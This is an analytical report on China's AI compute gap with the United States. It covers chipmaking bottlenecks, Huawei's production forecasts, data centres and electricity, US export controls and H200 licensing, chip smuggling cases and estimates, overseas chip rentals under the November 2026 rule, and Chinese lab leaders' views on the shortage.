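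China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. This is partly because Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which together have only as much computing power as 224,000 H100s. The H20 may still be better than the H100 at running models for users, because it has fast memory.

### How an AI chip is made, and where China is blocked

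China's future stock depends on how many chips it can make. The work passes through several stages, and foreign companies dominate most of them.

Design is the stage of chipmaking where China depends least on other countries. Huawei, Cambricon, Biren and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head all design AI chips. According to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), Biren's BR100 was reportedly the fastest chip on the market when the company announced it in 2022. Biren never sold it in quantity because export restrictions cut the company off from its manufacturer, TSMC.

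Lithography is the hardest stage to replace. A lithography machine shines light through a pattern to print circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest circuits require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength than the deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light of older machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines, and export controls keep it from selling them to China. Chinese factories instead use DUV machines and print each fine layer in several passes. Each extra pass adds time, cost and another chance of error.

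In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In its September 2026 study of Huawei, Epoch AI did not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

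At the fabrication stage, a factory turns wafers into processors. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's processors, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), in Shanghai, makes most of Huawei's newest ones. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors (the switches that do the computing) on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold density advantage through 2030.

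SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. In mid-2025, Blablová and Rahman cited reports that fewer than half of its 7-nanometre chips worked, compared with 90% at TSMC. The share that works, called the yield, falls quickly as chips get larger. In the simplest model it is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the chip. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, the yield would be about 18% for a processor of 665 square millimetres and 35% for one of 400. These are roughly the sizes of the two processors inside Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, and its successor, the Ascend 950. Huawei probably made them smaller to get more working silicon from each wafer. The price is that the newer chip counts as about 0.5 H100e and the older one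 as 0.76.

The 910C also relied heavily on foreign factories. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that TSMC had made the processors for the vast majority of 910B and 910C chips, and that Samsung supplied memory. Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through the company Sophgo, in breach of the export controls.

### Memory and packaging

An AI chip has to fetch numbers from memory as fast as it can calculate with them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes this possible by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make most of it. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had by then stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI expects them to use up this stockpile in 2026.

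China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to mass-produce HBM, and its technology is two generations behind. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT started about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will start 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei will have to share this supply with Cambricon, Alibaba and others. A smaller company, XMC, makes perhaps a tenth as much.

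Huawei has designed around the HBM shortage by selling a version of the Ascend 950 for each of the two stages of serving a model. The first stage processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The second writes the reply one token at a time, which requires repeatedly rereading the model's weights from memory. The 950DT, for writing replies, uses HBM, while the 950PR, for processing prompts, appears to use cheaper and slower memory of a kind that CXMT already makes in volume.

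The last stage is packaging, which joins processors and memory into one device. TSMC leads in packaging too, but Chinese companies such as JCET have decades of experience, and the controls do not cover most of the machines for bonding one chip on top of another. Huawei therefore plans to stack processors vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit in more transistors without finer lithography. It is starting with phone chips and does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Both layers must work for the stack to work. At the defect density in the example above, an 800-square-millimetre processor has a yield of 12%, so only one or two stacks in a hundred would work. Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors in 2028, made on a much denser process.

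### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI based its forecast for Huawei on the supply of memory. It expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026: 750,000 with the slower memory, 430,000 with stockpiled or previously smuggled HBM, 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM. Together they equal 880,000 H100e. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and they would provide less than 4% as much compute, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's margin of error.

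Neither company is its country's only supplier. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese production at about 80%, so all Chinese designers might make 1.1 million H100e in 2026. On the American side, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's chips in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Huawei's position gets worse once the foreign memory is gone. If it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI estimates that it would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. The reasons for the gap change over the period:

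| Nvidia's advantage over a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

CXMT's growth helps Huawei a great deal, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. By 2028, extra memory would help Huawei less than it would now. Epoch AI tested this with a deliberately extreme case in which smugglers bring Huawei ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories make for it. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100e, still only 11% of Nvidia's.

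The 1% figure leaves out the slower memory that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use, and Huawei could return to it if HBM stays scarce. The forecast also compares output by peak arithmetic speed, which favours Nvidia. By total memory speed, which matters more for generating replies, Huawei's output would be about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300. Huawei's chips may therefore be a reasonable purchase for serving users, even though there are far too few of them.

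Under Epoch AI's most optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be at least 13 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### The view from a satellite

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, provides a check on these numbers. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its compute from satellite images. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a roof show roughly how much power the building can use. Cottier and Bye excluded one zone because it had few cooling towers, and AI servers would need more, since they use over ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones. In the other zones, water vapour and blurred fan blades showed which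 buildings were running.

They then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips would have been available when each building opened. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were in operation, equal to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much compute.

Horinger is still large enough to train a strong model. If its chips ran at 25% of their peak 16-bit speed, a training run as large as Grok 4's would take about nine and a half months. At the same efficiency, Colossus 2 would take about three weeks. A Chinese lab could attempt such a run, but a rival could train several models in the meantime and learn from each.

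Expansion at Horinger looks slow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 104,000 H100e when another building opens in December 2026 and 141,000 when the following one opens in early 2028. Other Chinese sites may grow faster. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, already has about 123,000 H100e of Huawei chips, possibly for ByteDance, and could reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027.

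### Connecting many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs, equal to about 290 H100e, in a fast network. Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips, equal to about 180 H100e if they are B200s. Huawei's system has 1.6 times the compute but uses more than five times as many chips and fills 16 racks instead of one. Huawei plans to ship the next version, which connects 8,192 chips, at the end of 2026.

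Larger systems are harder to network, and they break down more often because they have more parts. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed simultaneously. Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips, so it arranges them in racks of 64 and groups of 1,024. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but data for a distant chip has to cross shared links that may be congested. When they are, chips have to wait for data and the system runs below its theoretical speed. Cao (2026), in *Supernodes hold promise to break China’s AI bottlenecks*, lists cost, power and scale as the remaining difficulties.

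How much this matters depends on the task. A mixture-of-experts model can spread its experts over many chips that exchange very short messages, which suits Huawei's design if the software keeps most of the traffic local. Huawei has not published measurements of how well its largest systems perform on other tasks.

Huawei's Ascend chips have a mixed record in training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Reuters reported that Ascend chips did some of the training for DeepSeek-V4. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out that this could mean the compute-heavy pre-training or only the lighter work that follows, and that Huawei did not specify which.

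DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, but only to serve users, according to TechNode (2026). This is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 and equals about 80,000 H100e. The schedule depends on how fast Huawei can produce the chips.

### Electricity

Large clusters of inefficient chips need a lot of power, and China has plenty. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). In the United States, data centres can wait years for a connection to the grid. OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap", and Elon Musk predicts that China will eventually have far more computing power than any other country, partly because of its electricity.

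China also builds data centres quickly. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that Chinese companies routinely finish 100-megawatt sites in under a year. They put China's data-centre capacity for all purposes at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. The United States thus has a little over twice China's data-centre capacity but about seven times its AI compute. Many Chinese data centres have empty space even though the country is short of AI compute.

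Huawei's Horinger site shows how far electricity can compensate for less efficient chips. It has 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100e, or 2.1 kilowatts for each. Nvidia's B200 uses one kilowatt and counts as 2.5 H100e. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a whole data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips, so one using B200s would need about 0.8 kilowatts per H100e. Horinger therefore needs at least two and a half times as much electricity as a B200 site for the same compute.

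China has enough electricity for this. At Horinger's rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, while China plans to add an average of 300 gigawatts of capacity a year. Wind and solar plants run well below their full capacity, but the planned additions would still supply far more than the chips need. Cheap and plentiful power lets China use chips that an American company might reject as wasteful, though for now it makes up for their poor efficiency much better than for their small number. A power shortage in the United States would narrow the gap by leaving American chips idle, but it would not give Chinese labs any more computing power.

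### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics of the controls think today's production figures don't show the long-term effect. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's software, which is newer and harder to use. If it can't buy them, it has to buy Chinese chips, report their faults and help fix them. The chipmakers then have more money and better information for the next generation. Epoch AI doubts that Huawei will catch up this decade, but thinks the performance of Huawei's chips could improve faster than their specifications suggest if this cycle takes hold.

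There are signs that Chinese chipmakers are displacing Nvidia in China. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the export controls, and its chief executive put the share at 50% in May 2025. In early 2026, Epoch AI reported that Huawei had become the largest source of AI compute in China by rated speed, after sales of Nvidia's H20 stopped. ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba's T-Head has sold 470,000 chips. A smaller company, Iluvatar CoreX, reported that its Tiangai 300 beat Nvidia's H200 on selected measures (DIGITIMES, *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power*, 2026). *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) notes that Huawei presented a faster schedule for its next chips in September 2026.

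T-Head's 470,000 chips equal only about 70,000 H100e, less than the Horinger site alone has. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations uses this kind of comparison to defend the controls. After the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow H200 sales, he argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei could not catch Nvidia and that the restrictions should stay.

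Critics claim that Chinese production is growing faster than it would have without the controls, and low output does not fully refute this. Banning Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's, while banning EUV machines and HBM limits how many Huawei can make. Huawei is already short of memory, so extra customers cannot raise its output much this year or next. Revenue from those customers can pay for factories that open later, so the critics' case is stronger for the 2030s than for the 2020s.

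Beijing also probably would not give up the effort if Washington relaxed its chip controls. The Chinese government named AI hardware as a national weakness in 2017, five years before the controls began. Rhodium Group says the government is trying to do without American chips to drive self-reliance, and expects it to continue even if American policy wavers. Sales of Nvidia chips would take some business from Huawei, but the government subsidises Chinese chipmakers and presses companies to buy from them, which can make up part of the loss.

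About a third of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. As the stockpile runs out, Huawei's output in 2027 will show more clearly how much Chinese factories can supply on their own.

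## Sales, smuggling and rented data centres

ChinaTalk estimates that just over half of Chinese companies' compute comes from smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, and another sixth from American chips they bought legally. Sales of Nvidia's H200 could have raised the legally bought share substantially in 2026, but the Chinese government kept most of those chips out.

### Licensed sales of the H200

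In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, so it counts as one H100e, but models running on it generate replies faster.

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review for chips whose memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second and whose total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H200's TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200 is well over the TPP limit.

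The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order. Total shipments of the chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples in the United States before export. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to avoid renting the chips to anyone under American sanctions, and the exporter must list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries.

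Chips that go straight from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, to China still face a presumption of denial. To avoid this, they have to pass through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff when they arrive. The bureau also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. Alibaba could therefore apply for H200s for a data centre in China but had little chance of getting them for one in Malaysia.

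Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then withheld import approval. In early November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips already there under licence need only Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. Their combined computing power equals two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

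The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be $4,000 a chip for 600,000 chips, but eight-chip H200 servers in China cost over $35,000 per chip a year earlier. Nvidia may have recorded most of the sales in other quarters, or not yet recorded them, or the stockpile may be smaller than the two people said. The cap on volume also casts doubt on the figure, because 600,000 licensed exports would require at least 1.2 million H200s to have been sold for use in the United States.

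### Why both governments blocked the same trade

An H200 adds to a Chinese lab's compute as soon as it is installed, so Washington barred sales to China until January 2026 and still attaches conditions. Those who favour selling focus on the longer-term effects. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". A Chinese company that builds its software around Nvidia's chips will probably want to buy Nvidia's later chips too.

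Beijing seems to expect the same effect as Kessler, and objects to it. A company that depends on Nvidia can lose its supply whenever American policy changes, as buyers of the H20 did in April 2025. In July 2026, The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted the companies to use Chinese processors for inference. This division is consistent with the mixed results of Huawei's chips in training.

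Beijing's refusal of imported H200s worsens China's chip shortage in the short run. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Maybank analyst who says that SMIC is working at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest Chinese chips. Imported H200s would therefore have taken few orders away from Chinese chipmakers in 2026. Fear of future dependence explains Beijing's decision better than a wish to protect this year's sales.

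Despite the block, several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s, and intermediaries brought in small numbers more. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that the export controls allow. The orders were worth over $35 billion at list price.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The United States still permitted the shipments. Nvidia had little reason to send more chips because a large stock was already stuck in Hong Kong, but politics may also have influenced the decision. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite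 US Approval* (2026) quotes the new chair of Nvidia's board, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace".

### How smugglers get servers into China

Most of the smuggling that investigators have described involves complete servers, each usually holding eight chips, and follows roughly the same steps:

1. A broker finds out which servers customers in China want.
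2. A company in another country, often in Southeast Asia, orders the servers in its own name and states that it will use them itself.
3. The manufacturer delivers them to that company.
4. A shipping firm repacks them and sends them to China.
5. A reseller there sells them on, unless the customer ordered them through the broker in advance. Chinese law does not forbid the sale.

The first three steps look like ordinary trade. Until November 2026, a company in Malaysia or Singapore with no Chinese parent company could generally buy the chips without an American licence.

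The largest criminal case so far concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers supposedly for the firm itself. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States. Supermicro shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, and a logistics company put them into unmarked boxes for the last leg.

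Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and "most" of them went to China, according to the indictment. The indictment gives a specific figure for the servers sent to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went there.

Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it bought. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras filmed Sun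 and another broker preparing dummies. Prosecutors say the two loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them between boxes and machines.

These are allegations, and all three defendants are presumed innocent. Police had arrested Liaw and Sun by the time the Department of Justice announced the charges, while Chang was a fugitive. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes that the company is not a defendant. Its chief executive later said the accused had deceived the company too.

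A second large case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 are. Some may have been in storage or on their way to a site, so the gap is much weaker evidence of smuggling than a criminal charge.

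### How much has been smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all the AI compute in China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

Every smuggled chip leaves the legal supply chain and reaches a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total separately at each of these points.

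The first estimate starts with reported cases of diversion. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro's servers account for about 141,000 H100e of this and Megaspeed's missing chips for 111,000, so two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the total. Epoch AI reduced the figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It assumed, for instance, that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers reached China, and it allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's did. It then scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody has found:

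smuggled chips = reported chips that arrived / share of smuggling detected

This calculation depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect. If 140,000 H100e from the reported cases reached China, the total is 175,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 560,000 at 25% and 1.4 million at 10%. Epoch AI used a median rate of about 25%, partly because researchers have found detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It gives the upper end of its range as 80% in one place and 60% in another. One arrest can expose years of earlier shipments, so smuggling is easier to detect than to stop, but the detection rate is still an informed guess. The estimate for diversion alone runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million H100e, with a median of 530,000.

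The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. Journalists found around 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, some with a few dozen chips a month and others with orders for thousands. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added roughly a fifth for chips that Chinese users import without a reseller. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e.

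Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two distributions, with more weight on the diversion side. Averaging narrows the interval, which is reasonable if the two sides are independent, but their evidence overlaps. Five of the smaller cases appear in both sets, and Supermicro's servers were popular with the resellers the *Financial Times* interviewed. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

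Agreement with other estimates is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and both ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100e and Epoch AI's grey-market model build on that figure. The three estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

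### Do tighter controls increase smuggling?

The best test so far is the period from April to July 2025, when the US government blocked sales of the H20. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in China during those months. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. China had legally imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100e in a little over a year, or around 50,000 every three months. The smugglers sold nearly as much computing power as the ban blocked.

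The ban did not necessarily cause those sales. The newspaper had no matching figure for the months before, and some of the smuggling would have happened anyway. Buyers most wanted the B200 chip, which has about 17 times the computing speed of an H20. A company that wanted B200s for training would hardly have settled for H20s, even if H20s had been legal.

The AI Diffusion Rule set another deadline in the same months. This worldwide licensing scheme, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025, was due to take effect in the week of May 13 and would have restricted sales to Southeast Asia. According to Fortune (2026), the Supermicro indictment quotes a message about an order of 512 B200s that ends, "Let us run fast before May 13!" The $510 million in servers allegedly went to China in the weeks around that date. If the message refers to the Diffusion Rule, at least some of the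 rise was a rush to beat the deadline. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

Epoch AI's yearly figures are inconclusive. They show smuggled compute tripling from 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, but the number of chips rose by only two-thirds, and much of the increase came from smuggling faster chips. Epoch AI also assumed that resellers could handle more chips during the H20 ban, so part of the rise in that period results from this assumption.

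Some evidence points the other way. Grey-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the H20 ban in July, though Beijing soon restricted H20 imports and it is unclear whether smuggling then recovered. Prices also rose in 2026, when Beijing was partly responsible for the shortage. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, and a Blackwell server cost more than 20 million.

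A shortage raises prices and so attracts smugglers, whichever government causes it. Tighter controls therefore probably increase smuggling. But the price of an H200 server tripled, which suggests that smugglers cannot replace everything the controls keep out. If they could easily bring in more servers, competition among them would have limited the increase.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that rents chips in another country does not need to import them. It can send its program and data to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, train a large language model there and download the weights, which fit on a few hard drives.

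This was legal because American export controls covered the movement of chips and not their use. A note by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. The bureau confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company needed a licence to own the chips abroad, but a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to the Chinese company.

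Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research, estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's figures imply 36%. Kok and colleagues cite an Institute for Progress projection, made before the new restrictions, that this rented compute would grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The increase would be twice Huawei's expected output for 2026. Chinese labs that rent also get large clusters with working networks and the newest chips, which the manufacturer can legally service.

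### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department announced on 16 November that it would restrict such rentals, and the rule took effect three days later. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, an unusual arrangement described in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will give "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau will decide applications case by case, so the rule does not ban rentals outright.

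"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. One H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. A cluster just under the threshold would need about five months to train DeepSeek-V3, and today's frontier models take far more computation.

The rule also covers data centres that already have their chips. An operator that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence even if it bought the chips for something else. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos on a social media app, are exempt.

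A separate part of the rule targets smuggling by requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers diversion likely. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files the required reports. If this requirement had existed in 2024, shipping servers to Company-1 would have required a licence, assuming the company operated in one of the four Southeast Asian countries listed.

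### Evading and enforcing the rule

The simplest way around the threshold is to rent a little from many data centres. The bureau has tried to prevent this by adding up the chips in "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network as if they were one, but an operator could avoid this by keeping its sites separate. If the threshold applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, as the wording suggests, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 unconnected sites to keep access to 1 million H100e. Splitting up the chips this way would make them unsuitable for large training runs. Inference would suffer less, because different users' requests do not depend on each other.

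Companies could also hide who the customer is. A start-up whose founders and engineers are Chinese but whose headquarters and parent are in Singapore appears to fall outside the definition. A Chinese company could also rent through a chain of resellers, as Chinese labs have done to reach Claude. But the rule covers indirect access and requires operators to check who owns their customers. American export law also treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an operator cannot protect itself just by not asking. The exemption for recommendation systems is another possible loophole. ByteDance uses chips both to recommend videos and to train language models, and an inspector who counts servers cannot tell which they are being used for.

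Inspecting data centres is in some ways easier than hunting for smugglers. A data centre stays in one place, and its operator has contracts, payment records and network records that it can hand over. The operator also needs more chips every year or two, so Washington can punish it by cutting off its supply. The bureau threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and worse treatment under the export rules.

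Private companies that do not want the risk may end up doing much of the enforcement. Within days of the announcement, at least two makers of Nvidia servers suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. Some of this may be temporary caution while companies wait to see how many licences the bureau grants.

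The legal position of older contracts is also unsettled. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about whether some past rentals were lawful "contestable". The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and companies are likely to object to the threshold and to how the rule combines sites.

### How far these chips narrow the gap

The table makes a rough comparison between ChinaTalk's estimates and the 14.4 million H100e in the United States, which is 72% of the world total Epoch AI counted at the time. Each row adds one source of chips to the row above. The last column uses the growth rates from the earlier worked example and assumes that methods spread instantly.

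| Compute available to Chinese companies | Total (H100e) | American advantage | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China or bought legally | 1.4 million | 10.6 times | 11 months |
| With smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 7.9 times | 10 months |
| With chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 5.1 times | 8 months |
| With the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong | 3.4 million | 4.2 times | 7 months |

Smuggling and renting together cut the American advantage in half, but they shorten the lag by only three or four months. Using Epoch AI's median for smuggling instead of ChinaTalk's would lower the ratio in the third row from 5.1 to 4.7. The table somewhat understates the American advantage, because the 14.4 million leaves out chips that American companies use in other countries.

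If the November rule ended all renting abroad and nothing replaced it, the ratio would return to about eight. The larger loss for Chinese companies would be the 1.8 million H100e that the Institute for Progress expected them to add in 2027. Beijing could make up a third of that by admitting the chips in Hong Kong. Doing so would require no new factory and, if Nvidia shipped the chips under licence, no further permission from Washington.

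## What Chinese lab leaders say about the shortage

Executives of Chinese AI companies have talked to journalists, fellow researchers, investors and shareholders about their lack of chips. They all treat it as a serious handicap, but they disagree about what else holds them back.

### Liang Wenfeng in 2024

In July 2024, an interviewer from the Chinese business publication Waves asked DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, whether he planned to raise money. Liang said that DeepSeek had never been short of it and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His hedge fund, High-Flyer, was funding DeepSeek and had a reserve of 10,000 Nvidia A100s.

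In the same interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same results: twice as much because their model designs and training were weaker, and twice as much again because they got less out of their training data. He also thought Chinese companies lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people for original research.

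### The Beijing summit of January 2026

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) held a summit on advanced AI in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is a shortened translation of the talks and the panel that followed. The panel's moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years.

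Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance at 20% and called even that "very optimistic". Some English-language reports, including eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), gave his figure as less than 20%. Lin thought American compute might be 10 to 100 times "ours". Estimates of the two countries' total compute stocks put the American advantage at roughly five to 11 times, so his range makes more sense if he was comparing single companies. He was more concerned about how labs use their chips. He said American labs put huge amounts of compute into next-generation research, while at his own lab "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute".

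Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening even though Chinese open models were doing well. In ChinaTalk's translation, his reason is that most American models are closed, but this would not hide a widening gap because closed models can still be tested. eWeek quotes him as saying that American companies have many unreleased models. This would be a better reason for worry, but outsiders can't check it.

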